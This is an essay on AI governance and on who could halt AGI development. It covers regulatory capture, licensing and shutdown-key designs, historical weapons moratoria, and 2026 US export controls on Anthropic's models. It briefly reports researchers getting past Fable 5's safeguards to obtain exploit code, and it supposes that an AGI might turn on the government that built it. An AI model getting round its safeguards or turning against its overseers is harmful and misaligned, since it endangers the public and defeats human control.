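Even when AI development is private, the government may not regulate it impartially, because an agency can come to serve the industry it oversees. This is called regulatory capture. Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance tends to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies, because it relies on them to deliver the service. President Carter later asked Kahn to help fix the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that the only effective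 remedy was to abolish it.

Thierer uses this history to argue against government control of AI, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants regulators to slow private firms. A captured AI agency might keep newcomers out and leave the leading developers alone. In the discussion under Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo called this a "selective pause", one that exempts the big companies that most need to stop. He said his disillusionment about it was part of why he left OpenAI. Tabarrok's example is American environmental law, which gives oil and gas projects exemptions that solar and wind farms don't get. He expects permits for AI models to favor some developers over others in the same way.

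Companies can capture a regulator without corruption if it depends on their expertise. Researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. An agency that needs a company's engineers to explain a model will find it hard to overrule them. Companies have also learned which arguments work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

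The U.S. government also has a financial reason not to halt AI development at home. Thierer likens private spending on AI to a huge stimulus program for the American economy. An administration that halted large training runs would put that spending at risk, possibly just before an election. The government may soon have a more direct financial interest as well. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that it take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, an idea that President Trump supports, according to the R Street Institute. The government already holds a special stake in U.S. Steel and has used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, though that is one case in a very different industry.

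Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, thinks the race with China has already compromised governments as regulators of AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that since 2022 many policymakers have embraced what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that removing safety oversight will make a country secure by helping it dominate AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between a few companies and one between two superpowers, and finds that neither is meaningfully regulated.

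The public also can't count on the companies to restrain themselves where regulators fail. When a reader asked Tabarrok why anyone would entrust humanity's survival to firms that care only about next quarter's profit, he replied that owners also care about what their assets will be worth later. A retiring farmer won't ruin the soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm. This incentive works for damage that a buyer can see and will have to live with, but much less well for a small chance of killing everyone, since shareholders would bear only a tiny part of that loss and would keep most of the profit from taking the risk. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that a chief executive whose company built AGI might be able to outwit or ignore the board.

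The American government, then, is a biased referee even without a project of its own. The player-and-referee argument now rests only on voters being able to change government policy more easily when there is no such project. *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sketches how they might do so. People angry about many different harms form a coalition against the AI companies, being seen to support the companies becomes politically damaging, and regulation follows. This depends on the idea of a race for national survival never getting too strong. A government project would probably violate that condition from its first day, and voters would be pressing the same politicians who were responsible for the project.

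### Keeping the brake outside the developer

If a developer cannot be relied on to stop itself, someone else needs the power to stop it. Three designs try to provide that power without leaving the firms entirely free.

Under a licensing system, several private companies keep developing AI, but each needs approval from a central body before it trains a significantly more capable model. Forethought offers this as an example of how to govern multiple projects well. The licensing body could slow every firm at once by withholding approval. If the law put the burden of proof on applicants, the body would not have to prove that a particular training run was dangerous. Each firm could also stop its own work. Congress could overrule the body, and so could the courts if it exceeded its powers.

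The licence would have to cover government training runs, or the state could do what it forbids everyone else to do. Kokotajlo has proposed that developers report the capabilities of their internal systems to the public, so that nobody can run a secret AGI project. Such a rule would also make regulatory capture easier to spot, because outsiders could compare what the agency knew with what it approved. The agency would still need its own experts, and Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build up that expertise now and avoid overregulating in the meantime. They do not think making AI safer has to mean slowing it down, but an agency with the staff they want would be better able to order a slowdown.

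Davidson has suggested letting only one project do pre-training, the expensive first stage. The project would also test its models for catastrophic risks and do whatever further training those two jobs required. It could not sell products, lobby or do anything else. More than five private companies would adapt its models, build products on them and sell access. Only the project could increase the compute used for pre-training, so Western developers would not race each other at that stage.

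Whoever governed the project could stop the next generation of models for the whole West with one decision. The companies could not start a replacement, though they would have the expertise and access to notice problems in the models they received. They would also want new models to sell, so would probably lobby against a long halt.

The weakness of Davidson's plan is that pre-training is no longer the only stage that matters. The work that OpenAI paused in July 2026 was reinforcement learning, which comes later. Companies could keep using reinforcement learning to improve the last model they had received unless the rules also limited large training runs at that stage. The project itself could build AI agents to do its research, so recursive self-improvement could begin inside the one organization that had no Western competitor to watch it. Davidson thinks more work is needed to establish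 whether anyone could reliably limit such a project's power. If a government ran the project, it would again have to police itself, though the problem would be smaller.

Bostrom proposes open global investment, in which one or more ordinary corporations develop AGI and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. The country where a company is based, probably the United States, would regulate it but promise not to nationalize it. He describes the result as a kind of dual veto, in which both the corporation and the government have significant power. The company's management could stop its own development, and the host government could block a product or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards.

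Foreign governments could also be given the power to shut down an AI company's data centers. Bostrom suggests giving each of M countries a cryptographic key with which it regularly sends a signed message to the data centers. They run only while at least N countries keep sending messages, so M − N + 1 countries can shut them down by stopping their messages. With nine countries and N set at four, a shutdown would take six countries. Bostrom intends this to protect foreign investors if the United States tries to seize the company. The same mechanism could enforce a slowdown if the countries agreed to use it for that, although it would cover only the data centers that had it installed.

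Wide ownership could also make a slowdown harder. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will defend the company against confiscation. These shareholders would lose money in a long halt and have the influence to oppose one. He notes that an AGI company might fend off a shutdown by citing Chinese competition, much as Zuckerberg did in 2018.

Bostrom does not say whether there should be one such corporation or several. If rivals were too close behind for the leader to pause, a government could license only one company. It might then subsidize that company, buy its stock and hold back its competitors. Like Aschenbrenner, he expects fast progress to outpace ordinary regulation, so officials might have to work inside the company or become its partners. Each of these steps would make the leading developer easier to stop, but would also give the government more of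 a stake in its success.

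## How governments have treated their own dangerous programmes

Governments have run dangerous weapons programmes since the 1940s. They have stopped some, occasionally overnight, and continued others against the advice of their own experts. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to stop a state AGI project, so these decisions are the closest evidence of whether an owner will give up a programme it has paid for.

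### The atomic bomb without a German rival

The Manhattan Project, which cost the United States about $2 billion, began as a race against Germany. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial program. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, did not know this and sent an intelligence unit, the Alsos Mission, to learn how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later remark that this discovery came eight months before the first American test.

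Work on the atomic bomb continued, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944. He says in *Rotblat Account* that he had joined only to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, most of those who had thought about it said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. The CERN Courier notes that few people at the laboratory questioned continuing, although it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Groves, interviewed by Freed (1963), recalled that the scientists who later opposed using the bomb raised no objection until Germany had surrendered.

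Rotblat's departure may not have been purely an act of conscience. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports a Rotblat biographer's view that the British pushed him out because he was still a Polish citizen and they were trying to settle a quarrel with Groves about foreign scientists. Groves's biographer Stan Norris added in a comment under the essay that Groves accepted the evidence by early December and tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working. The head of the project therefore also controlled information that might have led people to question it.

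Groves and the politicians both had reasons to continue the atomic bomb project. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war production, warned President Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion with no assurance of a weapon, and that failure would bring relentless investigation. He suggested a review by outside scientists. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and its leaders expected the bomb to be extremely useful. Their decision to finish it is therefore little evidence of how they would have treated a programme they no longer wanted. It does show how easily a project that began as a race can acquire a new purpose when the rival drops out.

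### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, hundreds of times as powerful as existing weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that owned the American weapons program, asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue it. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years, but none of the eight members present endorsed it.

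Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide, that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building one too, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs could be used to respond to a Soviet Super about as well as an American Super could. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a rival's test, even without inspections. A rival would have to test because theory alone could not show whether a design would work.

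So the President went ahead despite expert advice that a substitute existed and that he could watch the rival. The commission had voted 3–2 against development, but in a memorandum published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman that they could not finally resolve the matter themselves. According to the historian Patrick Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*, Senator Brien McMahon read the report aloud to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commenting as he went, and they recommended building the weapon. The defense secretary sent their recommendation straight to Truman, bypassing the other two members of the committee that was supposed to advise him. The three men met Truman on 31 January 1950 for seven minutes.

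Coffey thinks Truman mainly needed to look tough. The Communists had won in China, and days earlier he had learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, had spied for Moscow. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman says only that he has told the commission to "continue its work" and that this will go on until there is a satisfactory plan for international control. According to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

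In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York (1975), who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, worked out what the United States would have lost by holding back on the hydrogen bomb. He starts from the actual dates. The United States tested its first true superbomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion fuel in August 1953 and its first true superbomb in November 1955.

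York then supposes that the Americans had held back and the Soviets had not. The Soviet test of 1953 would have alarmed Washington into a crash program, with better computers and more experimental data than it had in 1950. York expects that program to have produced a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets still get theirs in November 1955, so the two countries have the weapon at about the same time. He thinks the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, because without the American test they would not have known that a much better design existed and would have had no fallout from it to analyze.

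York thought a few months' difference in the first test would not have mattered much, because going from a prototype to a large number of weapons usually takes several years, and the United States would have had a 500-kiloton fission bomb in the meantime. Coffey concludes from the same history that the arguments against the Super could have made no real difference, since the Soviets would eventually have succeeded and set off an American crash program. York's account also includes that crash program, but even in his worst plausible case the world's first superbomb comes about three years later than it did, which someone who wanted a slowdown would count as a success. With hindsight, York also thought the delay might have given Eisenhower and Khrushchev a small chance of preventing the weapon altogether.

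The committee's proposal was also fairly modest. The committee wanted more fissionable material and more tactical atomic weapons, and it supported an experiment that would use a little fusion fuel to boost a fission explosion. Much of the relevant physics would have advanced even if Truman had accepted the advice.

### Biological weapons in two countries

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of offensive research, while Nixon's science advisers wanted a complete renunciation. Nixon followed his advisers, confined the programme to defensive research, and had the Army destroy its stockpile over the next few years.

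*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that secret American field trials had demonstrated that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. But their effects were slow and depended on the weather, and the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons for retaliation. It had little to gain from making biological weapons acceptable, and the same article suggests that American planners also worried about poorer countries acquiring a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb".

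No foreign inspectors checked that Nixon's order was carried out, and the government did not fully obey it. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin it should have destroyed. The amount was tiny compared with the arsenal the Army had given up, but it took an investigation by another branch of government to make it public.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but has no inspection system. Within two years Moscow had set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that hid a growing weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected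 a weapons accident but did not get detailed inside evidence about the wider programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into its military biological sites.

Both superpowers had nuclear arsenals, so having a substitute for biological weapons can't explain why the United States ended its programme while the Soviet Union expanded its own. Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders that the new techniques of genetic engineering would make much better biological weapons. Many Soviet officials also seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating. If the Americans really had stopped, a secret Soviet programme became more valuable, because it would give the Soviet Union the only modern biological arsenal. The Soviet government had full control over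 its programme and used that control to keep it secret.

### Nuclear testing

The nuclear powers twice stopped testing without a treaty in force requiring it. The Soviet Union announced the first halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain completed their own series before joining at the end of October. After two more Soviet explosions in early November, none of the three tested for 34 months.

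During the testing moratorium, in 1960 and 1961, Los Alamos carried out about three dozen experiments with nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT, which American officials did not count as tests. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare a new series of tests. The Soviet government announced its return to testing at the end of August and exploded the first device in the series two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. In the language of AI treaties this was a breakout, and the Soviets prepared for it while the moratorium was still in force.

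The second halt has lasted far longer. Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear testing in October 1991. A year later Congress put a nine-month moratorium into a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush opposed the halt but signed because he wanted other things in the bill, and President Clinton extended it. So the legislature forced the halt on the people running the American program. This fits the argument for giving a body outside the developer the power to stop its work, although it also shows that an outside body can use that power on a program the state owns.

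Other countries again wanted to finish their tests before accepting a ban. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) describes how France and China strained the negotiations for a permanent ban by announcing that they needed more tests. Both had stopped testing by the end of July 1996, and the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so between 2006 and 2017.

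By then the established nuclear powers could get much of what they needed without test explosions. The United States had data from more than a thousand tests and gave its laboratories large budgets for computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments, so it could keep and even modernize its weapons. A ban also preserved its advantage. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that new American tests would lead other countries to test as well and give them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

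Monitors can detect most nuclear explosions with seismometers and instruments that sample the air for radioactive material, but they may miss small ones. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter argued that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The American government still worries about decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an experiment to help detect such tests, which China is alleged to be conducting in secret.

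Restraint on nuclear testing now looks fragile. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications of the test ban treaty, which has still not come into force after 30 years. In late 2025 President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, found it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and his officials' later statements did not clear it up. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, says that Washington and Moscow both threatened to resume testing. In September 2026 Hall still described the American and Russian moratoria as holding.

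### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme soon after becoming president in September 1989. It had produced six bombs, and a seventh was unfinished. Technicians dismantled them before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

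South African leaders had feared Soviet-backed forces in the region, including Cuban troops in Angola. They planned to reveal their nuclear bombs in a crisis to get Western governments to intervene. By 1989 the Cubans were leaving and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and the bombs had become an obstacle to that. Some historians also think that white leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress, though they disagree about how much this mattered.

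South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is the best example of what supporters of state control hope for. The programme was small and secret, one man had the authority to end it, and it was dismantled in less than two years. The secrecy made the dismantling harder to verify, because officials had destroyed many of the records before they invited inspectors in. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had to compare the remaining production records with the uranium itself, and they found no sign that any was missing. South Africa gave up the weapons but kept their highly enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient to produce, under international safeguards.

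### Research that governments paid for

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. This work, often called gain-of-function research, had been controversial since 2011, when two laboratories made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets through the air. The pause came after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax.

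The government had no rival to worry about here and only had to withhold grants. But many of the scientists argued that their work was needed for vaccines and surveillance. The National Institutes of Health halted 21 projects at first and later let 10 continue. The pause never covered privately funded research or laboratories abroad. In December 2017, case-by-case review replaced it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous work of this type.

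Forty years earlier, molecular biologists had stopped some of their own experiments before any government told them to. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off some kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 140 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

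The full moratorium had lasted about seven months. Scientists sacrificed little by observing it. They lost some time and priority but no products, since Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Most of the American researchers also depended on the National Institutes of Health, which turned the Asilomar recommendations into conditions for its grants. Governments were less restrained than the scientists, and the Soviet leadership was setting up Biopreparat at about the same time, partly to use the new genetics for weapons.

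### Private producers and the ozone layer

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a better comparison for competing firms, because companies were making money from the product, which was common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Producers resisted limits for more than a decade. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and they soon moved to a complete ban. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

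DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but got only about 2% of its revenue from them. It paused its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed less likely, and resumed it once regulation seemed likely again. In March 1988, weeks after telling senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. A firm that gave them up alone would have lost customers to its rivals. Under the Montreal Protocol they all had to stop, so DuPont could sell its more expensive replacements.

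The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists could check the results by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. All this required governments to act together and the industry to have something else to sell, but it did not require governments to own the factories.

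Technologies can also stall without anyone deciding to stop them. Researchers who study technologies that societies passed up often cite American nuclear power. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has stayed near 20% since the late 1980s. Stricter safety rules made the plants more expensive, although historians disagree about how much regulation contributed to the decline compared with poor management and slower growth in demand. Other technologies these researchers cite, such as geoengineering to cool the planet and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, attracted much less money than AI has.

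### The pattern among state programs

The cases are much better evidence that governments stop a weapons programme when the weapon adds little than that they stop when they have a substitute or can watch the rival.

| Program | Value, as its leaders saw it | Substitute | Could they watch the rival? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Very high in the war with Japan | None as powerful | Yes, by late 1944 | Continued |
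| American hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | High for Truman, low for his scientists | Large fission bombs | Tests, but not research | Continued |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Nuclear weapons | Poorly | Stopped |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | High and rising | Nuclear weapons | Poorly | Expanded in secret |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | High | Very limited | Large tests, but not all small ones | Stopped, then resumed |
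| American and Russian nuclear tests, from the early 1990s | Lower than before | Simulation and old test data | Most tests | Stopped |
| South African bomb, 1989–91 | Low or negative | Better relations with the West | Less important as the threat receded | Stopped |

Nixon could hardly monitor Soviet biological laboratories, but this mattered little because he thought American biological weapons were not worth keeping whatever Moscow did. Monitoring mattered more for nuclear tests, which both sides still considered useful, but it did not save the first testing moratorium. The second has lasted through much worse relations, probably because the nuclear powers could maintain their arsenals without testing.

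This reasoning is partly circular, because historians judge how much leaders valued a programme partly from what they did with it, and a president who has given something up has good reason to call it worthless. The hydrogen bomb is a useful check because both sides wrote down their views before the decision. The scientists thought the weapon added little, and Truman overruled them. So the opinion that matters belongs to the person with the power to decide, who may be thinking about the next election or about looking weak.

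Seven cases are also far too few for a reliable rule, and the United States was involved in five of them. In South Africa, several possible causes changed together, including the Cuban presence in Angola, so their effects can't be separated. The selection is probably biased as well, because programs that governments quietly drop may leave little trace compared with those that produce a bomb. Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and others worked toward nuclear weapons and stopped before building one, often under American pressure. Adding them would make governments look better at stopping, particularly when a powerful ally insists. Adding programs that are still secret would have the opposite effect.

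Even with these limits, the cases rule out the strongest versions of both positions. Governments sometimes close their own programmes, including large ones with military supporters. But having a single owner in control did not make governments close programmes they thought were valuable, and in the Soviet case it made cheating easier.

### Where AGI differs

AGI would be worth much more to its owner than germ weapons were to Nixon. A government could use it for intelligence, weapons design, science and economic growth, and these uses would become more attractive as the systems improved. Private firms are in a similar position, since selling access to advanced models is most of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, whereas CFCs were a sideline for DuPont.

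The current AI system may be the best available substitute for the next one. If a government could get most of the military and economic benefit from models it already had, a limit on new training would resemble the second test moratorium, in which the nuclear powers kept their weapons. But AI developers expect each generation to be much more useful than the last, and a government that believed them would not be satisfied with its existing models.

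Fermi and Rabi could rely on a test to reveal a rival's progress because the rival's designers needed to test their weapon. AI developers learn from experiments that produce no visible sign outside a data center, and they can use a new model internally without announcing it. York's reason for thinking a delay would be safe also applies poorly to AI. A country that fell a few months behind on the hydrogen bomb had years to catch up before its rival could build many. An AI developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model almost as soon as it is trained.

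Halting AGI development could be easier than halting work on the hydrogen bomb, because an AGI system might turn on the government that built it. Officials who believed this would have a selfish reason to stop, even if a rival carried on. They might not be convinced until there was an accident, as happened with research on dangerous viruses in 2014. The press reported those laboratory accidents within weeks, and the funding pause followed in the autumn. But after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government concealed the cause, and its weapons programme continued for more than a decade.

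## What governments can do to private AI firms, and have done

A state can stop an AI company from selling a model without owning the company. In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in one evening by sending a letter. Stopping the company from training its next model would be harder, because no existing American law clearly allows it. The president whose administration sent the letter also opposes a slowdown.

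### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter placing both models under export controls, which normally restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

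Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to the R Street Institute, they were down by midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived. The company's older models stayed available.

Lutnick did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including the small Claude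 Haiku 4.5.

If those tests were sound, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the government did not publish its own evidence. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that both Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns, so officials may have had other reasons for acting. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hindering defensive work.

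Some people in the industry thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. No other developer received such an order. The government asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but he resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

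Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, which stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and his letter restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press.

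He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and computing power to test them. The government therefore gained lasting influence over the company's releases without buying shares or passing a law.

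The order worked quickly because customers used the models on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners could cut off. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and the data center provides one for hosted models but not for open-weight models.

Anthropic could still train models under the order. It trained its new classifier during the ban and launched another model, Sonnet 5, as the ban ended. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, speculated that safety-minded people at Anthropic might welcome the order because it could slow development. The order may have slowed development slightly while foreign staff could not use the models. A year-long ban would have a much larger effect, since Anthropic would lose the revenue that pays for new training runs. But its competitors could keep selling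 their models and would presumably gain many of its customers. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A few months earlier, the government had pressed the same company to be less restrictive. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon limited how its model Claude could be used. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It could not enforce these bans technically, because it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

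The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to designate the company as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

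Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military, and formally designated it a supply-chain risk in early March.

Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order on 26 March, as Fortune reported. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it, and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions she was reviewing. Lin also found it implausible that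 officials feared sabotage, since they had just threatened to declare the company essential and were still trying to sign a contract with it. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they voted two to one to uphold the designation.

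CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the judges' disagreement in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to do so.

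Neither ruling settles whether the government could limit AI training, because procurement law covers only what the government buys. The appeals court's deference would help a president who wanted to slow AI development and could justify it on national security grounds. But the dispute also gives developers a reason to avoid voluntary restraint. The government tried to cut Anthropic off from every defense contractor in the country for acting on its judgment that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

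### Which laws could reach a training run

Most of the laws that governments have used or passed so far apply to finished models, or require companies to disclose information.

| Law | What it allows | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Restricting foreigners' access to a model | Not directly, though they could keep foreign staff away from it |
| Defense Production Act | Putting defense orders first and demanding information | Doubtful |
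| EU AI Act | Fines and removal of a model from the EU market | Not directly |
| California and New York laws | Fines for failing to publish safety plans or report incidents | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Nothing until Congress passes it | Yes |

Lutnick's June order was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Lawfare, this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

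The order may not have been lawful. The department cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the export rules exempt software already widely available, which gave Anthropic a plausible defense. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick had extended a law about technology transfers to cover people who were only using the technology. Anthropic complied and negotiated. The law firm Spencer Fane observes that the company faced criminal penalties if it did not comply.

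An American company that trains a model in the United States exports nothing unless foreign nationals work on it. The government could require licences for those employees. That would hurt the labs, which depend heavily on researchers born abroad, but the labs' American employees could continue the training run. Some of the excluded researchers would probably move to labs in other countries.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act to increase output for the Korean War. It lets the president make companies put defense orders ahead of others and allocate scarce materials. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) noted that President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for AI developers relied on the Act. To stop a training run with it, a president would probably have to redirect the chips to another use. The Act allows the president to control how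 a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defense. AI chips might well qualify, but it would be hard to argue that defense required leaving them idle.

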